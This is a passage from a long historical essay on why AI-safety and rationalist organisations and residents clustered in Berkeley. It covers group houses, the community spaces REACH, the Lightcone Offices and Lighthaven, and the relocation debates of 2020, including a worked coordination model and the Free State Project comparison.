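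| 80,000 Hours | 2016 to 2019 | Oxford | Talent pool; effective altruism hub; start-up contacts | None in its reasons for moving |
| AI Impacts | By December 2016 | – | – | Money: a grant paid through MIRI |
| New LessWrong team | From 2017 | – | – | Took over the site Yudkowsky started |
| CEA's Berkeley office | Decision to close in 2019 | Oxford | – | Staff: Labenz, formerly of the institute |

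The last column lists very different kinds of ties. Open Philanthropy's grants show that it had come to value MIRI's work, but they came several years after GiveWell reached San Francisco, so they can't have caused that move. AI Impacts' arrangement with MIRI is better evidence of influence, because a young project depended on an older one.

Other groups settled nearby. Leverage Research, which studied psychology and social organisation, worked in Oakland for some years. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative gives practical help to university researchers. Redwood Research does technical work on AI safety, and METR measures what AI models can do. Location alone does not show that these groups were tied to the first ones. Redwood and METR both began after 2020, when founders had several other reasons to choose the area.

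### The case that it would have happened anyway

If Yudkowsky had stayed in Atlanta and nobody had founded CFAR, Northern California would still have had Google, Facebook, Stanford and the University of California, Berkeley. Moskovitz would still have made his fortune there, and GiveWell would still have had reason to join him. OpenAI would probably still have started in San Francisco in December 2015, and some of its staff would have left to found Anthropic in the same city in 2021.

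AI safety researchers would have had good reasons to gather around those companies, which build the newest models. A researcher who wants a company to change how it trains a model is more likely to succeed if she knows the people who train it, and she may want to hire them or work for them later. Donors who made their money in technology take AI risk seriously more readily than most donors do. The two universities supply students every year. On this account, the Singularity Institute made a sensible choice early, and other groups later did the same for much the same reasons.

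This is a good explanation, and GiveWell's own account supports it. GiveWell came to the Bay Area for Dustin Moskovitz's Facebook fortune and the chance to meet other people like him. None of its published reasons for moving depended on MIRI. The field's most important funder later grew out of GiveWell.

The AI companies cannot explain the early years, though. OpenAI was less than a year old when 80,000 Hours described the Bay Area as the most active hub for effective altruism, and MIRI, CFAR and GiveWell were all there before OpenAI. For the years before 2016, the rival explanation has to rest on technology money, start-ups and universities. The Bay Area had all three, but New York and Boston also had money and universities.

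Amodei's presence on the 2011 call suggests that the companies were not entirely separate from the people around the institute. If the early groups helped to interest future founders in AI, then part of industry's seemingly independent pull began with those groups. One telephone call is far too little to establish that, but it does mean that imagining history without MIRI, while leaving OpenAI and Anthropic unchanged, may not be a fair comparison.

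### London, Oxford and the rest of the Bay Area

Two organisations that knew the Bay Area well chose to leave or close their offices there, which suggests that its advantage was not decisive. 80,000 Hours moved to London, and the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) decided in 2019 to close its Berkeley office. *CEA's 2019 Annual Review Appendix* attributes the closure to savings in money and time and the growing number of staff in Britain. CEA expected to lose no staff, because those who stayed in the Bay Area could work remotely.

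The Effective Altruism Foundation, whose research was directly about AI, made a similar choice. It studied how conflicts involving advanced AI systems could cause suffering on a very large scale. During 2019 it ran research workshops in Berlin, in the Bay Area and near London, so it could compare all three at first hand. It moved to London to "attract and retain staff better" and to work with researchers in London and Oxford.

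Existing colleagues mattered more in all these decisions than being near Silicon Valley. The three organisations went where their staff were or wanted to be, and two of them had British roots to return to. None left because it had lost interest in AI. The moves also show that a group could do serious work on AI risk from England.

London and Oxford are less useful for deciding whether MIRI mattered. They had an early AI risk institute in the Future of Humanity Institute, a leading AI company in DeepMind, and famous universities, and the Bay Area had a close equivalent of each. A cluster grew up in both places, as one would expect whether early institutes attract later groups or companies and universities do.

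A better comparison would be a city that had strong AI research but no early institute devoted to its risks, such as Toronto, Pittsburgh or Seattle. Someone could count the AI safety groups started in each city by 2020 per AI researcher living there, and do the same for the Bay Area. If the rates were similar, MIRI's presence probably added little. A rate several times higher in the Bay Area would be hard to explain by industry and universities alone, although rich donors could also have contributed. Someone could also ask the founders of Redwood and METR which other cities they considered and what they would have needed to choose one.

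Stanford is the best local example of a university drawing people in without much help from Berkeley. According to *CEA's 2020 Annual Review*, members of Stanford's student effective altruism group helped develop a summer research fellowship at the Stanford Existential Risk Initiative in 2020. More than 250 Stanford students applied for 20 places. The group's introductory courses had 195 participants that year, including some from other universities. The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) had paid for a full-time organiser for the group, so its growth was not purely local, but the students were at Stanford for reasons unrelated to MIRI.

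The initiative also gave its initials to MATS, a programme that trains newcomers to AI safety research under experienced mentors. It was at first called SERI MATS, but it came to be based in Berkeley, some 40 miles from Stanford.

Proximity to AI companies does not easily explain Berkeley's role in the field. By 2025 the field's best-known shared workspaces and venues, including Constellation, FAR Labs and Lighthaven, were in Berkeley, but Anthropic and OpenAI have their headquarters across the bay in San Francisco, and Google's is far to the south. Anyone who wanted above all to be near the companies would have looked for an office in San Francisco.

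In January 2025 Manifold, a company that runs a website for betting on future events, proposed a space in San Francisco for 100 to 200 people, to bring together effective altruists, AI safety researchers and start-ups. Manifold's *100-200 person coworking & events space in SF* (2025) praises the Berkeley venues for "cultivating a community" but argues that San Francisco is "where the cutting edge of AI development actually happens". It also points out that many effective altruists already lived in the city.

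The proposal advertises a new venue, so its writers had reason to stress what Berkeley lacked. Still, in 2025 they were citing proximity to the AI companies as a reason to open somewhere new. If the companies had determined where the field settled, it would have had such a place in San Francisco years earlier. The companies, donors and universities together can explain why so many groups are within an hour of San Francisco. The university and the people already gathered around MIRI and CFAR are more plausible reasons for choosing Berkeley, and the short train ride to the AI companies would have made that choice easier.

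## Accounts by residents: group houses, meetups, shared offices and venues

Most of the people who gathered around MIRI and CFAR worked for neither. Many were programmers with jobs elsewhere who knew each other from meetups, parties and shared houses. *The Relationship Between the Village and the Mission* (Arnold 2019) put their number in Berkeley at about 300. When Raymond Arnold visited in 2015, a friend who used to live in New York told him that New York had offered something like a weekly "rationality club", while Berkeley felt like a small village, where the friend ran into people on the way to the grocery store.

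*An EA's guide to Berkeley and the Bay Area*, written for effective altruists considering a visit or move, attributes the hub to the effects of founders and funders, and lists LessWrong, CFAR and MIRI among the founders. That may explain why the first people came. Housing and social life had a good deal of influence on whether they stayed and whether others followed. Residents and visitors wrote about both at length, often unhappily.

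### From meetups to Ward Street

Anna Salamon invited LessWrong readers to a Bay Area meetup on Sunday 29 March 2009, when the site was about a month old. She posted the notice that morning, according to *The SF Bay Area*. Over the next two years the meetups moved around the Bay Area, much as the institute did. They were held at a Berkeley Starbucks in October 2010, in Mountain View in February 2011 and at the institute's hall on Shattuck Avenue that June.

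In March 2011 a reader, LucasSloan, posted a call titled "Towards a Bay Area Less Wrong Community". The word "towards" suggests that two years of meetups had not yet produced a community. The Visiting Fellows programme was due to end in its old form that month, so readers were organising themselves as the institute prepared to stop housing people year-round.

Berkeley soon had visitors who came to see the community itself. A reader posted a "Berkeley visit report" in July 2012, and in September 2013 Julia Galef, then CFAR's president, posted a map of "Bay Area memespace", the ideas circulating there.

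At the start of 2018, the region's effective altruism meetups were still in the South Bay, at least an hour's journey from Berkeley, as Spikes (2018) recalled in *Reflections on Berkeley REACH*. But the community's centre had moved. In September 2023, a LessWrong user wrote in the title of what she called a public service announcement that the community was "in Berkeley/Oakland, not 'the Bay Area'".

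Group houses probably fixed the community's centre in Berkeley. Sarah Spikes, a software developer, had lived in several of them since 2015 and had helped to find, fund and run them. By the summer of 2017 some of the houses were close together. That July Scott Alexander, who wrote the popular blog Slate Star Codex and was about to move to California, told his readers that Ward Street was "quickly becoming the center of the rationalist scene in Berkeley". A three-bedroom, one-bathroom house there was about to become vacant at $4,100 a month, and he wanted people close to the community to take it. Two weeks later Katja Grace, who ran AI Impacts, published a post called "Be my neighbor".

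These notices are a clear example of path dependence. A blogger with readers all over the world offered the vacancy to people who would make the street more attractive to later arrivals, whereas a landlord would ordinarily have let it to strangers. He openly said that attracting more people was his aim. Sharing also made the rent affordable, at a little under $1,370 a bedroom.

In *The Craft is Not The Community*, Sarah Constantin (2017) wrote, "I live on a street with my friends as neighbors," and added that hardly anyone of her generation could say the same. Her neighbours had set up several shared houses and were planning a centre for children educated outside school and a *baugruppe*, in which future residents join together to build their own housing.

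A community of people in their twenties tends to scatter when they have children. In late 2017 another resident knew of three group houses with children, called Nexus, Asgard and Onward, where adults other than the parents commonly helped look after them. She and her husband were making "significant personal sacrifices" to move into Onward, where they expected he could work full-time and she part-time without paying for day care. A family that moved to a cheaper city would lose this help unless the other adults moved too.

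### The dispute of 2017 and 2018

Constantin liked living in Berkeley, but her essay started an argument about what the community was for. She thought it had become good at looking after its own members and bad at projects aimed at the wider world. She argued that a group can't do both well, because a project with an outside goal has to turn away incompetent people and a home has to take them in. She worked on drug development at an ordinary company and thought that was appropriate. She also thought AI research gained nothing from drawing most of its talent from one social group, though she credited the researchers with trying to recruit more widely.

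If Constantin was right, the village on Ward Street did little for the work that had brought people to Berkeley. Zvi Mowshowitz found this alarming. "The rationalists took on Berkeley, and Berkeley won," he wrote in *What Is Rationalist Berkeley's Community Culture?* (2017). He wanted the community to keep its mission, which for him meant saving the world, and feared that it was settling for comfortable lives. He lived in New York, relied heavily on Constantin's description, and admitted that people in the area could judge the community better than he could.

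Arnold answered during a drive across the country to move to the Bay Area. He was moving because, whenever he visited, he felt a "palpable buzz" that made saving the world seem a normal thing to attempt. He wrote that the buzz had changed his life. His account describes visits, which are usually more exciting than living in a place, and two years later he was much more guarded.

#### Loneliness

The most common complaint was that people moved to the area for community and did not find it. In his notes on a May 2017 meeting about making the community more welcoming, Arnold wrote that this had turned out to be the theme of the Bay Area's winter solstice gathering. People kept arriving on "a promise of community", but found that everyone wanted the time of "a tiny number of well-connected people" and that "everyone seems lonely and sad".

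Spikes explained that this could happen despite the many parties because much of the social life took place in group houses, where residents invited people they already knew and trusted. As the contact for newcomers, she could point them to the public meetups, but she had to tell them that the interesting conversations mostly happened at private events, to which she couldn't invite them. She would offer to meet them so that she could vouch for them later, but they rarely accepted, and she generally never heard from them again.

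Arnold also thought status was a problem. Everyone from newcomers with no friends to people who regularly dealt with billionaires seemed to be on a single status ladder, so people who would feel secure in an ordinary town felt behind. Those best at running a village soon got jobs in organisations working on AI risk and had no time left for it. He wanted people to be able to win respect simply for looking after the place. In January 2018 an anonymous visitor who had spent two months around the MIRI and CFAR offices raised similar worries in *Something about Status Ladders in Berkeley*, but described the stay as largely positive.

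Defenders of moving to the Bay Area tended to point to what people got in exchange for the loneliness rather than deny it. In February 2018 the LessWrong writer mingyuan, quoted in *The SF Bay Area*, described moving there as one of the best things a person could do about existential risk. Mingyuan wrote that it gave people jobs at organisations that shared their aims and put them among hundreds of like-minded people, some of whom would become collaborators on new projects.

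Both sides may have been right about different people. Someone hired by MIRI arrived with colleagues and a reason to be included, while someone who had read the same essays and moved hoping to join in had neither. Arnold's advice in 2019 fits this explanation. He thought moving made most sense for people who already had a job lined up or knew whom they would live with, and he suggested that others try a few months first. Although he was trying to build the village, he told people not to move for its sake alone.

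#### Other cities

Mowshowitz's second charge was that Berkeley grew at the expense of other local communities. He wrote that many of the best people left their local groups, "hollowing out and devastating" them, and he thought they felt no guilt because they saw those groups as feeders for the real community in Berkeley. Such losses do more damage to a small group. *Thoughts on the REACH Patreon*, by someone who had recently moved from New York (probably Arnold), puts the New York community at around 30 members, against a few hundred in Berkeley. At that size, losing three organisers would mean losing a tenth of the New York group.

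One reply came from a man who had stayed in Austin, Texas, for years because it was cheap, had a technology industry and suited him. He was sceptical of Berkeley as a hub and left only because MIRI hired him. He had run Austin's LessWrong meetup, and reported that his successor was doing a better job and that the group was growing. This single case shows that a group can survive losing its organiser, though not every city has a better one to take over. Arnold later asked people who were leaving for Berkeley to try to replace themselves first.

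The Austin man's comment is also rare direct evidence of what drew people. Lower costs, work and affection for Texas were all reasons for him to stay, but a job at MIRI outweighed them.

#### Talk in place of writing

One LessWrong commenter thought that in-person discussions, for instance at CFAR workshops, had "far outstripped" what anyone could read on a blog. In *The Craft and the Community*, the pseudonymous British writer Bendini (2017) wrote that enthusiasts went to Berkeley, stopped posting, and six months later no longer seemed like the people their friends had known, though he could not say what was happening to them.

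Residents found this criticism hard to answer because it was so vague. The new MIRI employee wondered how he could tell whether it had happened to him. Another commenter suggested a less sinister explanation, that people with friends nearby use their social energy in conversation and have less left for the internet. That seems likely, but the critics' main point would still stand. If the best discussion took place over dinner in Berkeley, readers elsewhere were missing it and had another reason to move.

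Oliver Habryka founded the new LessWrong team in 2017 because he thought the failing website was a bottleneck for the whole community, as he wrote when the team became Lightcone Infrastructure. Reviving the site gave people outside California a place to take part.

#### The price of a house

Bendini also thought the place was too expensive. He imagined a software engineer from Ohio who moves to a group house in Berkeley and takes a job at Facebook, 34 miles away. After work, meals, chores and 15 hours of driving, the engineer has 18 waking hours a week left for friends, exercise and the writing that first got him noticed. A three-bedroom house cost about $1 million, so a buyer needed a $200,000 deposit and then paid around $48,000 a year on the loan. Day care for one child cost $22,800 a year.

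Residents criticized the example. "Who lives in Berkeley and works at Facebook?" one asked, pointing out that there were trains. Shared houses were a better answer, because their members split the rent and the child care. Another resident said her husband was setting up a homeschooling centre that should cost half as much as day care. A critic replied that if successful people had to found their own schools, the Bay Area must be a terrible place to bring up children. The loan payments on Bendini's house are $4,000 a month, almost exactly the rent on the Ward Street house. So for people willing to share, the main obstacle to buying was the deposit, which kept them renting.

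Bendini had written most about high housing prices and was promoting an alternative, a new community in Manchester, England, where houses were cheap and the first members had already moved. In a comment under the essay, the owner of a house there wrote that members of the project had moved out owing about £3,000 in rent and bills, and that he now thought the project was doomed. Another commenter disputed the amounts.

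#### Whose accounts survive

It is hard to say how common these experiences were. Unhappy people had a motive to write, and the meeting behind Arnold's notes was held to discuss what was wrong. But few who left early and quietly have given an account, and those who stayed may have had reason to be tactful about their friends and employers. The anonymous visitor had not had good experiences when raising the subject in person. *The Seeker's Game*, a 2023 collection of short scenes from Berkeley life, has the same weakness. Its author said she did not know how representative the stories were and asked readers to fill in a poll.

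In the LessWrong discussion of Arnold's 2019 essay, one commenter had "mostly given up" on Berkeley as a village and thought the people who moved there were mostly bad at the things a village needs. Arnold wrote that the community wanted to support people but often didn't.

### Complaints in a small community

Several women in the rationalist community have alleged sexual misconduct, including abuse, according to a copy of Wikipedia's article on the community at PrivacyTools, which cites reporting by Ellen Huet of Bloomberg Businessweek. Huet argued that the movement's admiration for extremes could give people clarity but also "provide cover for destructive or despicable behavior".

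Living and working in the same circle makes such conduct harder to deal with, though the allegations don't show that it was more common there than among other people of the same age. A woman who accuses a colleague may also be accusing a housemate's close friend, or someone who could influence her next job application. The people she would complain to may know both her and the colleague. The controversy over CFAR's alumni council in 2018 arose from such a case.

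That year Spikes's community centre, REACH, set up a panel to help resolve disputes. She thought nobody was addressing some important conflicts, but worried that a panel might only stir up drama. In November the Effective Altruism Meta Fund gave $5,000 for the panel's work. A volunteer panel might settle a quarrel between housemates, but it would be a poor substitute for an outside investigator in the case of a serious accusation.

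A related worry is about small groups that demand a great deal of their members. In *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?*, Ozy Brennan, who belongs to the community and finds a lot to like in it, counts perhaps half a dozen with very strange beliefs, including two that came to believe they were dealing with demons. That is not many for a worldwide movement. Still, a newcomer who relies on one house for a bed, friends and work has few outsiders to ask whether its ideas make sense, and high rents make it harder to leave.

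### REACH: a place to turn up

Residents and their funders opened three shared places between 2018 and 2023, each on a very different scale.

| | REACH | Lightcone Offices | Lighthaven |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opened | March 2018 | August 2021 | September 2023, for bookings |
| Main cost | Rent of $4,500 a month, later $6,000 | About $110,000 a month | About $20 million to buy and renovate |
| Early funding | Founder's savings, small donors, guest rooms | Large grants | Loans |
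| Who could use it | Anyone in the community | Invited members and their guests | Groups that booked it, and a few residents |
| Size | About 100 people at its biggest early party | More than 100 regular members | Events for up to 600, beds for 80 |

The Berkeley Rationality and Effective Altruism Community Hub, or REACH, began because CFAR's office had become hard for visitors to enter. The office had served as an informal meeting place until it began requiring badges. When Spikes held her first effective altruism meetups there in February 2018, guests had to get past a sometimes-locked gate, a door and a lift.

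She found another space on the ground floor of a group house called Event Horizon. The space had been a café where rationalists met regularly, and before that the office of MIRI and CFAR. This description fits MIRI's old building on Shattuck Avenue, so the community had probably moved back into rooms MIRI had left.

Spikes paid the March rent herself and spent about $1,000 more on supplies. She then applied for a community-building grant from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), where she had worked until the month before. CEA turned her down because the group had no track record and she had not defined success clearly enough. She paid the April rent too, and asked the public for donations. In just over two weeks, people pledged $2,500 a month. Together with one-off gifts and income from two guest rooms, this barely covered the rent.

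The refusal set off another argument. In *Humans need places*, Ben Hoffman argued that anyone who had paid to bring people into the community had a duty to help look after them once they arrived. He thought funders neglected such work because its benefits were hard to count. One commenter found it ludicrous that the Bay Area, with its many group houses and parties, should need another place to meet. But Spikes had started REACH because those houses were private. According to a later comment under the essay, Hoffman withdrew his support because of how REACH had behaved.

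By June, between 3 and 10 people worked there on a typical day, and regular events drew 10 to 40. Spikes reported on LessWrong that around 300 different people visited from 26 April to 30 August, signing in 909 times, or about seven times a day. She guessed that at most 80% of visits were recorded on the sign-in sheet. Arnold also estimated the whole village at 300 people, though some of the visitors were from out of town.

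In a survey that July, one user said that before coming to Berkeley they had worried about finding people to socialise with outside work, and that REACH had solved the problem. The survey probably reached only people who liked the place enough to keep in touch. *Thoughts on the REACH Patreon* describes how its writer, who already had several friends in the Bay Area, did not feel at home until one of REACH's weekly meetups. The writer later added that their views had changed, without explaining how.

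Money remained short. In June the landlady raised the rent from $4,500 to $6,000, and donors made up the difference. Spikes signed a lease through the end of August 2019, but estimated that she needed about $6,600 a month to keep the place open. Later that year, two institutions agreed to help. Spikes listed $24,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative in October and $14,000 from CEA in December, by which time she had the visitor numbers CEA had wanted. Together the grants covered less than six months' costs. She had given up a well-paid software career to run the place and had taken a part-time job to pay her own rent.

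### The Lightcone Offices

Much more money was available for professional AI safety groups' workspace. In August 2021 Lightcone Infrastructure, the former LessWrong team, opened a shared office in Berkeley for people working on existential risk and related subjects. Lightcone (2023) put the monthly costs at $70,000 for rent, $5,000 for contractors and $35,000 for food and drink, the last of which was almost as much as six months of REACH's rent after the increase.

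Lightcone thought it was paying about one and a half times as much rent as it needed to. It had started in a building run by the office company WeWork, which let it open within three weeks, and then spent about a year deciding where to go next while avoiding a long lease. Its money came mainly from Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to the EA Forum discussion *Where did/does Lightcone get the money to run?*. In 2022 it also received a good deal from the Future Fund, the charitable arm of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX.

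The offices provided furnished desks and free lunch among peers, which gave new groups good reason to choose them over an office in another city. More than 100 people had more or less permanent access, and between 500 and 600 used the offices in all, including guests and people who came to parties. Three organisations, AI Impacts, Encultured and the research group FAR, had their main offices there. Trainees from the programme now called MATS came for two and a half months at a time.

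Even so, Lightcone told members in January 2023 that it would close the offices, and their last day was 24 March. It had planned to move the offices to the Rose Garden Inn, a Berkeley hotel it was renovating, but decided to close them outright instead.

Habryka's main reason was that he no longer trusted the movement he was helping to grow. FTX, whose founder had been one of effective altruism's biggest donors, had collapsed in November 2022 amid a huge fraud, and Habryka did not think the dishonesty was far out of line with the rest of the movement. He also believed that people worried about AI had played a substantial part in founding DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, and so might have sped up the technology they feared. An office that helped everyone in the field would also help the projects that were doing harm.

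He also had doubts about the social effects. With more money and status around, he worried about being left out of some inner circle, although he was one of the best-connected people in Berkeley. He had given in to pressure to keep interesting but slightly awkward people out of the offices, and called this "probably a terrible mistake". Many researchers had told him that they thought more clearly once they got away from Berkeley, though he did not know whether their work bore this out. He had helped build the community's meeting places, but some of his complaints were the same ones that people mostly at its edge or outside it had made in 2017.

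Habryka suspected that some of his reasoning came from an ordinary dislike of seeing his surroundings become more professional, a dislike for which people often invent grand explanations.

His colleague Ben Pace had more practical objections. He thought that running two sites would take too much of the team's time, and that it was hard to experiment on people once you had offered them desks. He was also disappointed in what the members did for one another. Few new projects had come out of the offices, except among people who already knew each other well, perhaps because the members socialised elsewhere. This doesn't fit well with the simple theory of hubs, in which people start things together because they sit near each other. The house in Santa Clara had been much poorer, but its residents cooked, ate and argued together.

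Members stayed in the area after the offices closed. They lost a subsidy, but by then most of their colleagues and housemates were nearby. In September 2023 FAR announced its own shared workspace, FAR Labs, also in Berkeley.

### Lighthaven

The Rose Garden Inn became Lighthaven, a campus of seven buildings with gardens in south Berkeley. Lightcone Infrastructure announced it at the end of September 2023 in *The Lighthaven Campus is open for bookings*. It had 45 bedrooms for up to 80 people, more than 20 session rooms, and space for conferences of 50 to 600. Retreats and conferences would cost roughly $100 to $250 per person per day, and parties $25 to $75 per person. Groups whose work Lightcone thought was good for the world could get large discounts or use it for free.

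The Berkeley property and its renovation cost about $20 million, which the team attributed mainly to Bay Area property prices and labour costs. Jaan Tallinn, who had once been content to support the institute from ten time zones away, lent about $16.5 million for the purchase. According to the EA Forum discussion of Lightcone's finances, there was also a construction loan of $3.3 million, which brings the two loans to about $19.8 million.

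Hire fees could help with the running costs but would not pay off sums like that for a long time. At $175 per person per day, in the middle of the advertised range, a three-day conference for 300 people brings in $157,500. Lightcone would need about 127 such conferences to take in $20 million, before running costs. It said at the outset that it did not expect much profit. The debt also ties Lightcone strongly to the place, because it can't simply give notice and leave as a tenant could.

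Early customers came from inside and outside the field. Manifest, a conference on forecasting, met there on 22–24 September 2023, a week before the announcement. It filled the largest indoor space, and the organisers set up a video feed outside. MIRI and CEA staff praised the venue, as did the organiser of a workshop for the Topos Institute, a mathematics research group. The campus is now listed on the rental site Peerspace, including for weddings. The buildings listed there include Aumann Hall, Bayes House and Cantor Cottage.

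A reader later asked why Lightcone, which regretted its offices, had put so much effort into Lighthaven, which looked like a grander version of them. Lightcone answered that Lighthaven mostly charges for what it provides, which makes people less inclined to flatter the host. Only 10 to 20 people worked there permanently, including Lightcone's own team, and Lightcone chose them more carefully. Most of the space went to programmes and events, many of which brought in people from neighbouring communities. Lightcone still valued meeting in person as much as before, but it had changed its mind about whom it wanted to support.

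In September 2026, people worried about AI still gathered at Lighthaven. *Public hands* (Thornton 2026), a mocking report for the Oakland Review of Books, describes a Monday evening there for anyone frightened that AI would kill them. Cassie Thornton sat under a tent, ate gluten-free pizza, and listened to a panel that included a researcher from Redwood. The moderator spoke of 500 people, but Thornton put the audience at about 70, and at 30 by the end. Posters advertised a march in San Francisco to demand a pause in AI development, from OpenAI's headquarters to Anthropic's and on to City Hall.

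## Attempts to leave: the relocation debates of 2020 and 2021

Residents had complained about Berkeley for years, and 80,000 Hours had moved back to Britain in 2019, but the community as a whole had shown little interest in leaving. One LessWrong reader wrote in 2020 that a serious debate about leaving the Bay Area would have been "unthinkable" a few years earlier. The pandemic broke up group houses and closed offices, and for about a year both the community and MIRI openly discussed relocating. These discussions come closest to testing how firmly the community was tied to the area.

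### What the pandemic changed

In September 2020 mingyuan, who had once urged people to move to the Bay Area, published *The rationalist community's location problem* on LessWrong. mingyuan wrote that people had been telling Berkeley's rationalists to live somewhere better ever since the first of them settled there, but that nobody could agree on where. Suggestions included New York, Australia, Prague, Blackpool, a castle, a private island and "wherever the speaker is from".

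Mingyuan had always dismissed proposals to leave. Several hundred people had found jobs, rented or bought houses, enrolled in schools and made friends in Berkeley, and getting them all to move together seemed too hard. By September 2020, work and school were remote, tenants could end expensive leases, and nobody could see their friends anyway. Most of the rationalist houses mingyuan knew had moved or dissolved. Most of the people who remained did so because some of their friends were still there, they hoped the others would come back, or they didn't know where else to go.

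The pandemic made it easier to leave the Bay Area and temporarily removed much of the benefit of staying. During this period, Mingyuan asked readers to argue for particular places and described what a new home for about 300 people would need.

Some requirements could rule a place out. Most of the Berkeley rationalists were American citizens, and the others had already gone to great trouble to get American visas, which counted in favour of staying in the country. Daily life had to be possible in English, and the government and neighbours had to tolerate unusual ideas. Roads, hospitals and rubbish collection had to exist already, which ruled out the private island. Mingyuan also wanted cheaper housing, quick deliveries, good medical care and streets where people could visit each other on foot, and thought sparse suburbs were terrible places to build a community. Crime, schools and weather were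 lower priorities.

A new location needed to allow group houses, which the community had come to rely on partly because Bay Area rents were so high. Many American towns prohibit unrelated adults from sharing a home, so most group houses would be illegal there. The community could not easily move to such a town, even if it was cheap.

### A poor place to live, a good place to recruit

The most substantial reply conceded that the Bay Area was "a terrible place to live in many ways". Its writer had no doubt that the community should move if the aim was to make its existing members happy, but thought the Bay Area was much better for spreading ideas and getting things done. The writer argued that MIRI could more easily persuade a top programmer to move there than to Montevideo, Blackpool or even Phoenix, and that the Centre for Effective Altruism could introduce people to professors from Berkeley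 and Stanford. Someone who occasionally read LessWrong but did not yet belong to the community was also more likely to live in the Bay Area than anywhere else the community might choose. The only possible exception the writer could think of was Austin, and the writer was not sure about that.

The Bay Area would have had its universities and programming jobs without MIRI, but some of the occasional readers lived nearby because the community did, so the advantage of having them there grew with each arrival. The reply therefore supports both the view that the Bay Area was simply the best option and the view that early arrivals had made it the best option.

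Other readers doubted that the advantage was so large. One pointed out that Seattle's rents were 20% below Berkeley's and 40% below San Francisco's, that Washington state had no income tax, and that Seattle was probably the second-best place in the country to hire programmers. A resident of North Oakland, who had lived there for six years, mostly in group houses or with a partner, thought the complaints were exaggerated and reported paying more than $1,000 a month in rent in only one of those years.

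A reader in New Orleans objected to having a single hub and advised people to go home. The reader argued that one person applying careful reasoning to local problems might achieve more in a city where nobody else was trying than in Berkeley, where hundreds were. This reader owned a three-bedroom house in New Orleans, with a separate unit to rent out, and paid less than $1,000 a month for housing overall. Another reader replied that a lone rationalist may find that nobody listens and burn out, and that people working on the same problem do better together. The reply seems right about research, which needs colleagues, but less so about reforming a city's voting system, which needs local allies.

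Several people thought a second hub was more realistic than a new main hub, because it would need only enough people to sustain itself, not everyone's agreement. New York had long been a second hub, but it kept losing members to Berkeley. One reader thought a scheme was unlikely to get past the planning stage unless it made sense for the first household even if nobody followed. Some residents had already looked at Moraga, a quiet suburb across the hills from Berkeley. They found houses about five times as far apart as in Berkeley, no pavements, and no natural place to meet.

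### Why everyone might stay

A hypothetical example shows how 300 people could stay in Berkeley even though all of them would be glad to leave. Suppose each person gains 0.1 for every member of the group living in the same city, including themselves, and another city is worth an extra 10 to each person because it is cheaper and quieter. When *m* people have moved, each person still in Berkeley gets 0.1 × (300 − *m*), and each person in the new city gets 10 + 0.1 × *m*.

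| People who have moved | Value to each person in Berkeley | Value to each person in the new city |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | – |
| 50 | 25 | 15 |
| 100 | 20 | 20 |
| 200 | 10 | 30 |
| 300 | – | 40 |

If they all moved, each would have 40 instead of 30. But the first person to go would have only 10.1, so nobody wants to be first. Once 100 people have gone, the two places are equally good, and the next person does slightly better by following. If fewer than 100 have gone, those who moved would rather come back.

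The same arithmetic shows why 2020 was unusual. Suppose a lockdown cuts the value of each nearby member from 0.1 to 0.02, because people can hardly meet. Staying in Berkeley with all 300 is then worth 6, while leaving alone is worth just over 10, so people scatter without any agreement. When the lockdown ends and each neighbour is worth 0.1 again, someone who left alone will want to move to wherever most of the others are. The scattering produces a new hub only if enough people settle in the same place before the lockdown ends.

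The example assumes that everyone prefers the same city, but the community had no such agreement. If three groups of 100 each moved to a different favourite city, everyone would end up with 20, less than they had in Berkeley. Real people also value a few close friends or colleagues far more than other members, so a household or an employer such as MIRI might move happily without 100 others.

### A pledge to move together

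One way out of such a trap is an assurance contract, a pledge that takes effect only when enough other people have signed it. The main reply cited the Free State Project, whose founders asked libertarians to commit to moving to one American state once 20,000 had signed. The participants chose New Hampshire. According to the reply, they got the signatures and moved, and the state now had 20,000 libertarians interested in building hubs.

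Far fewer than that had moved. Motherboard (2016) reported that the project reached its target on 3 February 2016, which gave participants five years to relocate, and that over 2,000 had already moved. By May 2022, more than a year after the deadline, the total was about 6,200. Even if all of them had signed, only about 4,200 of the 18,000 people who still had to move in 2016 had done so, which is less than a quarter. The Concord Monitor reported in March 2026 that the organisation put the total over 25 years at between 6,000 and 10,000. That is 30% to 50% of the number who signed, though some of the later arrivals may never have signed.

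The Free State Project's pledge was deliberately weak. Signers declared their "solemn intent" to move, but an essay on the project's old website said the statement "isn't a promise", to win over libertarians who weren't sure where they would be living in six or seven years. A stricter pledge would probably have gathered fewer signatures but given the organisers a better idea of how many people would come.

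The project's record is discouraging when applied to the example above. If all 300 members signed and 30% to 50% of them moved, the new city would get 90 to 150 people, which might or might not be enough for the others to follow. At the threshold suggested in the reply, perhaps 50 signatures, each mover would end up with half of what they had before, even if everyone kept the pledge. More than 200 people would need to move for the signers to be sure of gaining even if nobody else came.

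The Free State Project gained influence in New Hampshire even though only a minority of the 20,000 people who pledged to move there did so. At least half a dozen people affiliated with the movement now hold seats in the state legislature, and the House majority leader celebrated the movement's successes at its 2026 conference, which drew about 250 people. The rationalists never adopted a pledge. The writer who proposed one found the project interesting but was "too tied to my group house" to take part.

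### MIRI looks for twenty acres

MIRI had a payroll and a board and had already moved many of its staff, so it could relocate without persuading 300 people. In *2020 updates and strategy*, published in December 2020, MIRI reported that it had largely moved its operations to more rural areas in March. Many of its researchers spent the year living and working together in quarantine groups, and MIRI secured a rural residence for staff who wanted to avoid cities.

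The researchers reported "surprisingly large benefits" from being somewhere quiet with several colleagues. They thought they were coordinating better and changing course sooner when an idea wasn't working. MIRI compared this to small research retreats, where its staff often had unusually productive conversations, and wanted to bring some of that quality to everyday work.

It is hard to know how much of the improvement came from the countryside. The researchers had also moved in together, as the fellows on Benton Street had done in the middle of Santa Clara, and a large house in Berkeley might have given them much of the same benefit. They were also judging their own productivity, in an abnormal year. MIRI's main example of faster thinking was its decision to turn away from the research it had started in 2017, which Nate Soares said had "largely failed". Abandoning a failing project sooner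 is a gain, but the researchers would probably have found this one disappointing in Berkeley too.

MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, about $600,000 above its central forecast, and attributed most of the increase to relocating staff and taking precautions against the virus. A permanent move would have cost far more, because MIRI would have had to buy land.

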